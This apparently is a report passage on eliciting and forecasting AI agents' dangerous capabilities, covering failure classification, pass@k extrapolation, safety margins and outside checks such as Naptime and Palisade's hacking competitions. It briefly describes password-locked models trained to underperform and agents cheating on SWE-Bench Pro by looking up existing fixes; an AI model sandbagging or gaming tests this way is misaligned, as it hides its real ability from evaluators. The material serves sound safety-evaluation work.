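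Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate an agent's ability, since the agent might have failed later for another reason. METR accepts this because it wants to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work. It is stricter about discounting successes, and lets an evaluator alter and rerun a task for being too easy only if the task has a clear bug or people now find it significantly easier than before. This makes it harder to lower a score that indicates dangerous capability by calling the successes accidental.

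When METR published the guidelines, it had not used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the categories were natural groups that behaved as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### Later tests of the categories

METR partly tested the scheme later in 2024, in its evaluation of GPT-4o. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and 6 as trade-offs (4%). In 12% of all the mistakes, GPT-4o stopped before it had enough information.

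METR then tried to correct one type of spurious failure, in which the agent jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. It took ten failed runs, rewound each to the mistake, and resampled the agent's next action until it avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action until they ran out of tokens.

This is some evidence that failures labelled "spurious" are worth fixing, but also a reason not to count them all as successes. If 40% of the 78 spurious failures were recoverable, fixing them would rescue about 31 runs. But the 40% comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. METR had also chosen tasks where it expected spurious failures, and some runs might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. METR didn't put similar effort into the "real" failures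 to see whether they persisted, so it didn't test the other half of the scheme.

Later work on other agents shows how much the totals can depend on the sorting rule. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) sorted the same failures into four categories twice. When it checked for time limits first, it attributed 17.3% of them to lack of capability. When it checked for capability first, the share rose to 24.3%, and lack of capability went from the smallest category to the second largest.

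*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tells its labeller to name the single root cause of a failure and ignore the symptoms that follow from it. *UniACE* allows several labels per run, so its percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. Either approach works, but the evaluator should choose one before reading the transcripts.

### Forty failed runs

Suppose the model had one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks. It solved 30 of the 70 that take an expert less than an hour (43%) and 12 of the 30 longer ones (40%). Those rates are suspiciously similar, because a model should do much better on easier tasks. The evaluator reads all 40 failed runs on the shorter tasks and makes the corrections below. The results in the last column are invented.

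| Cause of failure | Runs | Correction | New successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour time limit | 12 | Rerun with six hours | 5 |
| Scoring bug that rejected a correct answer | 6 | Rescore | 6 |
| Agent stopped early | 5 | Show the remaining budget and rerun | 2 |
| Reasoning error | 17 | None on the test tasks | 0 |

Before the corrections, the evaluator can claim that the model solved at least 30 of the 70 shorter tasks in this set-up. The 40 failures don't show that those tasks are beyond it. Six answers marked wrong were correct, so the overall score should already have been 48%. If all 17 runs that hit the time limit or stopped early went on to succeed, the score would reach 65%. The developer's threshold of 50% lies inside that range, so the evaluator can't yet say whether the model is above or below it.

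The time limit also explains why doubling the tokens changed so little. Twelve runs ran out of time before they could use the tokens they already had. The test should not have a one-hour limit, because the criminal group has three months.

After the corrections, the model has solved 43 of the shorter tasks and 55 of the 100 overall, which is above the threshold. Of the 27 shorter tasks still unsolved, ten failed again on the rerun. The evaluator should read those ten failures too, since removing one cause often exposes another. If all ten turn out to be reasoning errors, the evaluator can claim that the model solved 43 of the 70 shorter tasks once three known faults were removed, and that there is no known easy fix for the rest. The model might still solve some of them with a better prompt or tool, which the evaluator should look for using development tasks.

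The reruns also gave the model a second attempt at 17 tasks. If the model solves tasks like these one time in ten, luck alone would produce about two of the seven rerun successes. All seven successes still show that the model can solve those tasks, but counting them inflates its single-attempt success rate. If the developer's threshold refers to that rate, the evaluator should run all 100 tasks again with the corrected set-up.

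Rerunning also avoids some arguments about labels. Five of the 12 runs that hit the time limit might have gone wrong in their first ten minutes, and another reader could reasonably move them to the reasoning group. Given six hours, these runs will either recover or fail for a reason that is easier to see.

### Checks on a plateau that remains

The evaluator can then raise the cap several-fold, as METR did when it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens. A small increase is too weak a test. If each doubling adds 3 points and the standard error is 5 points, the gain from one doubling is hard to distinguish from noise, while an eightfold increase adds 9 points. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is much better evidence of a plateau than a comparison of 5 million with 6 million would have been.

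Changing one part of the set-up at a time shows which part was holding the score down. An evaluator with little time can instead loosen every limit at once, and separate the effects only if the score rises. Swapping the scaffold is less informative when the new one does worse. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated a time horizon of under an hour, on a slightly different set of tasks. This showed that Codex worked poorly on those tasks, but it didn't show that METR's own scaffold was the best available.

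If the score on the development tasks keeps rising while the test score stays flat, the evaluator has probably overfitted the scaffold to the development tasks. METR's guidelines suggest also testing an earlier, less fitted version. If that version scores higher on the test tasks, the later tuning has lowered the test score.

Success should also fall fairly smoothly from the easiest tasks to the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation, and a few successes on very hard tasks may come from lucky guesses. Widely varying scores on repeated attempts at one task can also indicate a problem. METR gives the example of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which might mean that the instructions have two reasonable readings or that the task sometimes crashes.

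The evaluator can test the whole procedure on a model whose ability is already known. If an older, well-studied model scores much lower than expected, something is wrong with the procedure. METR also suggests, but doesn't firmly require, testing the procedure on a *password-locked* model, which has been trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluator should be able to recover the full score without using the password. However, a model locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than one that learned to underperform in some other way.

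To check whether its test suite was limiting scores, METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. The result was about 10 hours, far above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, so the suite could register higher scores. The 10-hour figure is too high, because the method picks the luckiest agent on every task and may include some cheating.

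### A flat curve describes one method

Even a plateau that passes all these checks applies only to the method that produced it. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped, although resubmissions and fresh attempts both did. The useful resubmissions presumably came early and used few tokens. McFadyen and colleagues don't know why a larger token budget helped so little. They suggest that the model may have lacked medical knowledge, the judge may have been unable to tell good answers apart, the scaffold may have been unsuitable, or some combination of these.

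So the hacking evaluator should replace "plateaus at 55%" with a claim that others can check: the score rose by less than a point between 10 and 40 million tokens, with a named scaffold, one submission and no fine-tuning. That claim leaves open what several submissions, a team of agents or a fine-tuned model might achieve.

### One long run and several separate ones

A token-budget sweep can give a different curve from separate runs at each budget because, as METR points out, an agent may plan around the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has 40 million tokens may spend the first 10 million mapping the network, and it scores zero if the evaluator cuts the run off there. The same agent might have tried the most obvious weakness and got in if it had been told from the start that it had only 10 million.

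Long runs can also hide gains that a larger budget would produce. An agent with 40 million tokens may choose a plan that takes 20 million and then have nothing useful left to do, so its curve is flat from 20 million onwards. With 200 million it might choose a more ambitious plan. Extending the old runs wouldn't reveal this, because the agent has already committed to the smaller plan. To test the plateau, the evaluator has to start new runs and tell the agent about the larger budget.

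Separate runs at budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens use 75 million tokens per task, against 40 million for a single long run that covers the same range. For an agent that ignores its budget, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done, the two methods may give almost the same curve. The evaluator can check this by running a handful of tasks both ways at one small budget, and do a full set of separate runs only if the scores differ.

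## Estimating how much capability remains unseen

Suppose the hacking evaluator had found no such faults in the failed runs, so the score is still 42%. The evaluator tried each task once, but a criminal group might try each target a hundred times. The evaluator can't run a hundred attempts per task, but can estimate the headroom by extrapolating the capability curve. The estimate depends heavily on the formula chosen for the curve, because very different formulas can fit the same few points.

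### Two formulas for repeated attempts

The log-linear form adds the same number of points each time the number of attempts, *k*, doubles:

pass@k ≈ c + d·log₂(k).

Here *c* is the score with one attempt and *d* is the gain per doubling. The formula has no upper limit, so it eventually predicts scores above 100%. It must fail at some point, but we can't tell where from the formula.

The exponentiated power law avoids impossible scores:

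pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)), with *a* negative and *b* positive.

As *k* grows, k^(−b) shrinks towards zero and the predicted score approaches exp(0), or 100%. The formula therefore assumes that the model would solve every task with enough attempts, which is false if a task needs a tool the model doesn't have.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) fitted this power law to mathematics and programming results with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It described most of the curves well, but one Llama model's results on formal proofs followed it poorly, and the small Pythia models solved no competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Repeated attempts can still reveal much more capability. One model solved 15.9% of a set of software repair tasks with a single attempt at each, and 56% with 250.

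Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways from one another. An evaluator could in principle measure the full curve on an old, cheap model and shift it to fit a new model's first few points. That would be risky for hacking tasks, where newer models have usually gained more from extra tokens than their predecessors.

### Two limits from the same five points

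Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) provides some of the best public data for trying out these formulas. It covers 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on them 16 times.

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | – |
| 2 | 34% | 6.9 points |
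| 4 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 49% | 4.0 |

Each gain is about one point smaller than the one before. Epoch AI projects that if this continues, the next three doublings will add 3, 2 and 1 points and later ones will add nothing, for a total gain of about 6 points and a limit near 55%.

But each gain is also about 0.83 times the one before. If the ratio stays constant, the remaining gains add up to

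4.0 × 0.83 / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 20 points,

which puts the limit near 69%. Epoch AI did not make this calculation, but it fits the five points about as well.

The next table extends the data in four ways. The one-point rule is Epoch AI's, and the other rows are calculated from Epoch AI's figures. The power law uses a = −1.31 and b = 0.22, which make it pass through the scores at 1 and 16 attempts.

| Assumption | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Limit |
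|---|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink by one point per doubling | 52% | 55% | 55% |
| Gains shrink by a constant ratio of 0.83 | 52% | 62% | 69% |
| Exponentiated power law | 54% | 75% | 100% |
| Log-linear, 4 points per doubling | 53% | 73% | None |

Sixteen more runs would barely help to choose between these assumptions, because their predictions differ by only about two points, or six problems, at 32 attempts, compared with 20 points at 1,024. The power law looks the least likely of the four to hold. It already runs one to two points below the measured scores in the middle of the range, because the real curve bends faster than a power law can.

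Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 32 times. Its score rose from 29% to 46%, with successive doublings of the number of runs adding 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 points. Epoch AI estimated that the score would level off below 50%. The choice of extrapolation rule matters much less here. About half a point remains to be gained if each gain is one point smaller than the last, and about four points remain if the gains shrink by a constant ratio. An evaluator can trust an extrapolated limit more when the last measured gain is small.

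As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. That makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were nearly solvable, but ten is a small sample. At 95% confidence, up to about a quarter of the 125 unsolved problems, or nearly 11% of the benchmark, could still have been solvable within 100 attempts.

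### The pooled estimate and what happened next

Epoch AI then pooled 127 runs of various models. Together, these runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and assumed another 6 for all the other models, which gave a limit of 70%.

This estimate assumes that the models' extra successes would never fall on the same problems, which makes it too high, but it also relies on the one-point rule, which may make it too low. With constant ratios instead, the two main models would add about 24 points. The total would then reach 101% if the other models added as much as ChatGPT Agent, so some of the gains would have to overlap. Epoch AI called this part of its analysis guesswork, and the 70% applies only to the models it had in October 2025.

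Epoch AI also assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, leaving 20% that were sound but out of reach. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. In the three easier tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. If many of these were among the 125 unsolved problems, wrong answer keys helped flatten the curves.

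Scores have since risen well past 70%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the three easier tiers, before the corrections. By June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version and 88% on the harder Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer model scored 98% on Tier 4. The October estimate was about older models, so these scores don't refute it, but as a limit on AI in general it would have been wrong within eight months.

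### Predicting many attempts from a few

Curves of this kind depend mostly on the hardest tasks, because those tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures as attempts accumulate. Thirty attempts are enough for most tasks that the model solves fairly often, but they have only about a 3% chance of including a success on a task that it solves once in a thousand attempts.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how this produces a power law. On any one task, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over all tasks falls much more slowly if enough tasks have a tiny *p*. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* appears exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). An evaluator can therefore estimate how *p* varies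 between tasks and calculate the curve from that, instead of drawing a line through the scores.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do this with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain how often the model solved each task. The predicted score is then

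pass@k = 1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)].

Suppose the hacking evaluator runs every task several times and gets α = 0.42 and β = 0.58. The average success rate is 42%, but most tasks are either easy or very hard for the model. The formula predicts that the model would solve 68% of tasks with 5 attempts, 84% with 30 and 96% with 1,000. Applying the simple pass@k formula to the average score would give 93% with 5 attempts, a bad overestimate, because it assumes that every task has the same 42% chance of success.

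Kazdan and colleagues tested their method by making predictions from 10,000 attempts spread over a whole benchmark and comparing them with results from 10,000 attempts at every problem. The beta method came closest. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms often predicted scores above 100%. One reason is that evaluators usually calculate pass@1, pass@2 and so on from the same runs, so a lucky run raises several points at once and the curve can look smooth even when it is wrong. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues did better than the straight line but consistently underestimated the score at large numbers of attempts, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

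Kazdan and colleagues also suggest giving the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest successes so far. For the hacking evaluator, this means retrying the 58 unsolved tasks before making more attempts at the other 42. The approach worked well on simulated data, but its benefit was hard to isolate on real benchmarks.

The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its own failures. A criminal who reads the error message and changes the plan may do much better than predicted. A beta distribution also assumes that every task has at least a small chance of being solved, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, as it does with the power law. The method can therefore reasonably predict what 1,000 attempts would achieve, but it can't estimate a ceiling below 100%.

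### Successes too rare to see

Some attackers will try many different prompts instead of repeating one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how the highest success probability among the prompts rises as their number grows. The researchers convert each prompt's success probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

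For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 1,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 100 tries. The line then predicts that the best of 10,000 would work about 5% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 13%. An evaluator who tried each of the first 100 prompts once would probably have seen no successes.

Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, and their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is useful for a warning but too imprecise for a threshold, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. For most of their tests, they could also calculate the probability of a particular short output directly from the model. Evaluators can't do this for an agent's two-hour break-in, so measuring a success rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of repeated runs.

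Some evaluators divide long tasks into milestones and test each separately. If a model has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, it has a one in 10,000 chance of passing all four. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a case in which Phuong and colleagues started two Gemini models ten times from each of four milestones. Both models failed all forty runs, and the reported upper bound on either model's chance of completing the task was below one in 2,700.

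Forty failures at the whole task would have given an upper bound of about 9% by the same statistical method. Most of the difference comes from treating the four milestones as independent. If one missing tool caused all forty failures, adding it could raise all four probabilities together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often an agent completes the full task. The evaluator prepares the starting point for each milestone, and an agent that reaches that point by itself may be in a quite different position.

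### Forecasting an expensive run from a cheap one

For long agent runs, evaluators would like to predict from a 5-million-token run what a model would achieve with 50 million. AISI lists how to do this as an open question and is developing methods. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests such forecasts. It cuts off each agent run after 5–20% of the budget and shows the scores so far to a forecaster, which may be a language model or a curve-fitting program. The forecaster then predicts a range for the best score at later points. Its forecast has to beat a baseline that assumes no further improvement. When a run really doesn't improve after the cut, the baseline is exactly right and no forecast can beat it, so the main measure leaves those runs out and the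 paper reports them separately. An evaluator trying to recognise a real plateau should look at those separate results first.

Evaluators can run a similar test on their own logs. If an earlier model's runs lasted 50 million tokens, they can hide everything after the first 5 million, forecast the rest, and compare the forecast with the actual results. This uses no new compute. The comparison shows how large the forecast errors were for that model, though the next model may behave differently.

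### Forecasts with weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of future models at two levels of elicitation. For low elicitation, they used their own simple scaffold, which had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a cap of 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they used the best publicly reported scores. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the simple scaffold scored about 33%, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold.

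Their forecast had two steps. They fitted a straight line between the release dates of leading models and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between those ratings and benchmark scores. In tests on past data, the method's typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points, sometimes over periods as short as two months. For early 2026, it predicted about 55% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 85% with high. (The paper also gives these figures as 54% and 87%.)

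Results described earlier allow a rough check of these forecasts. The leading score in OpenAI's early 2026 audit of the benchmark was 80.9%, a few points below the high forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, more than 20 points above the low forecast. The second comparison is less exact because Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold and may have set different limits on runs. Even so, the forecast was much more accurate for strong elicitation than for weak. The predicted gap between the two was about 30 points, but the actual gap was probably only a few points.

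Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for models trained to reason at length, which may explain why simple scaffolds did much better than expected. The high forecast used an S-shaped curve that rises towards 100%, but OpenAI's audit suggests that a model solving every sound task would score only about 84%, slightly below the forecast of 85%.

The paper's forecasts for the Cybench hacking challenges were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. The gap between a simple scaffold and the best public one therefore partly reflects how hard people have tried. On a test that few people have worked on, a small gap is weak evidence that little capability remains unseen.

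### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the score at which a model would be dangerous and the lower score at which the developer promises to act. It allows for improvements after the test. In an example protocol from 2024, METR proposed first deciding how much risk is acceptable and what ability would create that risk, then adjusting the measured score to account for further training or some number of months of elicitation.

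METR sorted its example tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. A model's total across the levels gives a time horizon, so gaining one full level multiplies the horizon by four. If a model would be dangerous with a horizon of eight hours and later elicitation could add one level, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches two hours.

METR had only rough estimates of past elicitation gains and left the size of the adjustment open. It did offer one very cautious threshold, a horizon of one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm through autonomous action, even after training with up to four times the compute. Leading models have long passed this threshold, so it no longer helps in assessing them.

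A developer could instead set the margin from its own records. Suppose nine earlier models gained 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 points on the hacking test in the six months after the first report. If a new model is like those nine, the chance that it gains more than all of them is

1/(n + 1) = 1/10.

An 11-point margin therefore has about a 10% chance of being too small. If 50% is the dangerous level, the developer should act at a score of 39%, so the model that scored 42% needs the extra safeguards. Reducing the chance to 5% would require records of 19 models, and few developers have that many for any one test.

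The margin would also have led to unnecessary safeguards in most past cases, since only two of the nine gains would have taken a model from 42% to 50%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how much harm the model could do.

The calculation depends on the new model being like the old ones, and recent evidence suggests that it often isn't. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a margin based on older models' token gains may be too small. In ordinary coding, the gain from a better scaffold has shrunk from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about one point for Opus 4.5, so a scaffold margin from 2024 would now be far too large. Separate margins for tokens and scaffolds, with more weight on the latest models, would avoid mixing these trends but would rest on even fewer examples.

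Percentage points can mislead as well. A model that scores 95% can't gain 11 points, and a model that scores 2% may gain almost nothing until it learns some missing skill. A time horizon works better for setting a margin because it has no fixed maximum, provided the test includes tasks long enough to measure it.

### Allowing for methods nobody has tried

All these forecasts extend a trend that evaluators have already measured, such as the gain from more attempts or tokens, or the usual rate of improvement, so they can't account for a new method. In a small example from FrontierMath, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's pool had solved, and it was the only one with web search. GPT-5 solved just one such problem in 32 runs. If web search was the reason for ChatGPT Agent's 14 successes, as Epoch AI suspects, extending GPT-5's curve could not have predicted most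 of them.

Longer curves therefore can't guarantee that a model lacks an ability, so the best response is to forecast a probability range instead. The evaluator specifies an actor, a budget and a period, then estimates how likely that actor is to reach each score. The forecast can account for the chance that someone finds a better method. The developer agrees in advance to treat the model as dangerous if, for example, the upper end of a 95% range crosses the threshold.

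Suppose the hacking evaluator expects more of the same effort to raise the 42% score by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of reaching 50% is then about 9%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone finds a technique worth another 10 points. The chance of reaching 50% rises to about 27%, and most of that 27% comes from cases where someone finds the technique. The score that the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding rises from about 51% to 58%.

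The least certain input, the 20%, has the most influence on the answer. The evaluator could estimate it from how often later techniques produced a jump for earlier models. If large jumps have been rare, the range will be narrow enough to use. If new methods regularly double scores, the range may be so wide that nearly every model crosses the threshold, which gives the developer a reason for caution even without a precise forecast.

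Evaluators can check such ranges against later results. If they publish 90% ranges, about nine in ten of the scores that other people later reach should fall inside them. A handful of models is too few to tell a good forecaster from an overconfident one, because a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the later score only 70% of the time will still be right on all five of five models about one time in six.

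## Using other teams and competitions as a check

The least certain number in the hacking evaluator's forecast was the 20% chance that someone finds a much better technique. The evaluator can test that number by asking another team to look for such a technique. If a team with similar time, money and access can't raise the 42% by much, the first effort was probably adequate for that level of resources.

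How much the evaluator learns depends on how good the other team is at finding improvements. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the first effort was weak or adequate. A capable, independent team would raise the score of a weak effort 70% of the time, and would seem to raise the score of an adequate one 10% of the time, through luck. If that team fails, the chance that the first effort was weak falls from 50% to

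(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

A team that shares the evaluator's scaffold and habits might improve a weak effort only 30% of the time. If that team found no improvement, the chance that the evaluator's effort was weak would fall only to about 44%.

What a second team's result shows also depends on where the team starts. A team that starts from scratch shows whether 42% is typical of two weeks' work, while one that starts from the evaluator's finished scaffold shows how much another two weeks would add, which is closer to measuring headroom. Neither result can show what a criminal group would find in three months.

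### METR's declaration

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare in their report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they don't expect another team to improve much on their test score. They should also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggests testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected score with what the model later achieves.

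The declaration takes little effort to make, but it turns "we tried hard" into a prediction that somebody else can prove wrong. METR also describes a check that takes less work, in which a third party reads the transcripts of the test runs to confirm that the evaluators explained and properly handled every failure. A careful reader could catch a missing tool this way but is less likely to discover a better method, because the transcripts show only what the agent did with the scaffold it had.

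### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. Some of the tests gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to reply with the input alone, without any reasoning. Scores were low, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt hacking or defence.

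Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, then built an agent called Naptime for the same tests. The model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger. It had up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checked whether each answer worked. Before using the agent, Glazunov and Brand ran Meta's original prompt to confirm that they could reproduce the low scores.

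The best reported score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. A score of 1 means the model passed every test, and partial solutions earn part of a point. These figures compare Meta's published scores with the best of up to 20 attempts by Naptime. The table gives a like-for-like comparison for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test and method | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
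|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The scores in the memory corruption rows come from a corrected version of the tests. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended, much easier way to cause a crash, and removing it lowered Naptime's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. The scores in both rows were also measured with a better crash detector, which on its own raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.12 to 0.26. Naptime raised it by only another 0.06.

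Naptime therefore overturned Meta's result on buffer overflows, but much of its headline gain on memory corruption came from extra attempts, better measurement and faulty tasks. A third team could have beaten Naptime with very little work, since adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's best buffer overflow score from 0.26 to 0.72.

Later teams still find large gains on some tests. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a scaffold that solved 62.2% of SWE-Bench Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 44% for an older public scaffold, SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the new scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.6 points with one model and 8.4 with another. The public leaderboard doesn't list SWE-agent's costs on SWE-Bench Pro, so the larger gain on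 that test may partly reflect higher spending.

A single team can imitate part of this check by running another team's scaffold. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking challenges with both Google DeepMind's own scaffold and one from the vendor that wrote the challenges. The model solved 11 challenges, but they didn't report a separate score for each scaffold, so readers can't tell whether it solved any with the vendor's scaffold that it failed with Google DeepMind's. The model also had only 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one command, and changing the scaffold would not have shown what it could do in a longer run.

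### Palisade's two competitions

A competition brings in several teams at once. In March 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, added AI tracks to two capture-the-flag events (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

The first event, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. It drew 403 teams, most of them human. To make entry easy, the organisers chose cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer. They had tested Palisade's in-house agent on similar challenges and set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half. That agent was the product of about five weeks' work on an earlier benchmark.

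| Agent | Solved, of 20 | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | Custom scaffold, about 500 developer-hours |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | Off-the-shelf product with a prompt for hacking challenges |
| FCT | 19 | Entry from a frontier AI company |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 17 developer-hours, using two existing scaffolds |
| Cyagent | 18 | Entry from academic researchers |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Entry from an individual |
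| Palisade's in-house agent | 14 | Design from Palisade's earlier work |

The organisers' trials suggested that AI would solve about ten of the competition's challenges, but four of the seven agents solved 19. An evaluator who relied only on the in-house agent would have reported at most 14.

The result shows that these particular challenges needed little new engineering by March 2025, which would be useful to someone worried about what novices could do. It doesn't show that 17 hours of work are as good as 500. Both agents had solved nearly all the challenges, so the test couldn't have shown an advantage for the larger effort. The 17 hours also built on scaffolds that other people had spent much longer developing.

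The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder. It had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. Two AI teams entered four agents between them. CAI solved 20 challenges, and Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2.

Most of CAI's lead over Palisade could come from one feature, the ability to interact with external machines. About two thirds of the challenges required it, and Palisade hadn't designed its set-up for it, which left Palisade's agents roughly 21 challenges they could attempt. If CAI's successes were spread evenly across the event, about seven were among those 21, close to the five that Palisade's best agent solved. Petrov and Volkov don't break the results down this way, so we can't tell from the data how much the rest of CAI's 500 hours of engineering contributed.

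Even so, the comparison can show an evaluator that a set-up which passes an outside check on one kind of task may elicit a model's abilities poorly on another. Palisade's Claude Code agent matched the best score in one event, but in another a week later it solved a quarter as many challenges as the winner.

Competitions can also be too hard to be a useful check on elicitation. According to Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, and about 70% of the teams that entered also solved none. No reasonable amount of prompt work would have raised Claude's score.

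### Developers and outside evaluators testing the same model

Comparisons between a developer's effort and an outsider's are still unusual. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

In a recent comparison, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran models in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran some of them in OpenAI's Codex. Each attempt had a 100-minute limit.

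| Model | Developer's score | CAIS with Codex | CAIS with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

With 731 tasks, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points between two scores if their errors were independent, and a smaller one here because both teams used the same tasks. The Claude scores therefore agree reasonably well, and CAIS's 3-point lead over Anthropic could be due to chance. The gaps of 15 and 16 points for the two smaller GPT models are too large to be due to chance, and using Codex removed most of the difference. For GPT-5, CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points between the two scaffolds, so the earlier finding that competent scaffolds perform about equally well in ordinary coding has exceptions.

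An outside score can also be lower because the outside team was stricter about cheating. CAIS found that agents could look up existing fixes in a project's history or online, and it blocked both routes. If a developer's setup left them open, some of the developer's extra points would come from cheating.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek had reported that the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were new to the model, so CAISI couldn't have picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

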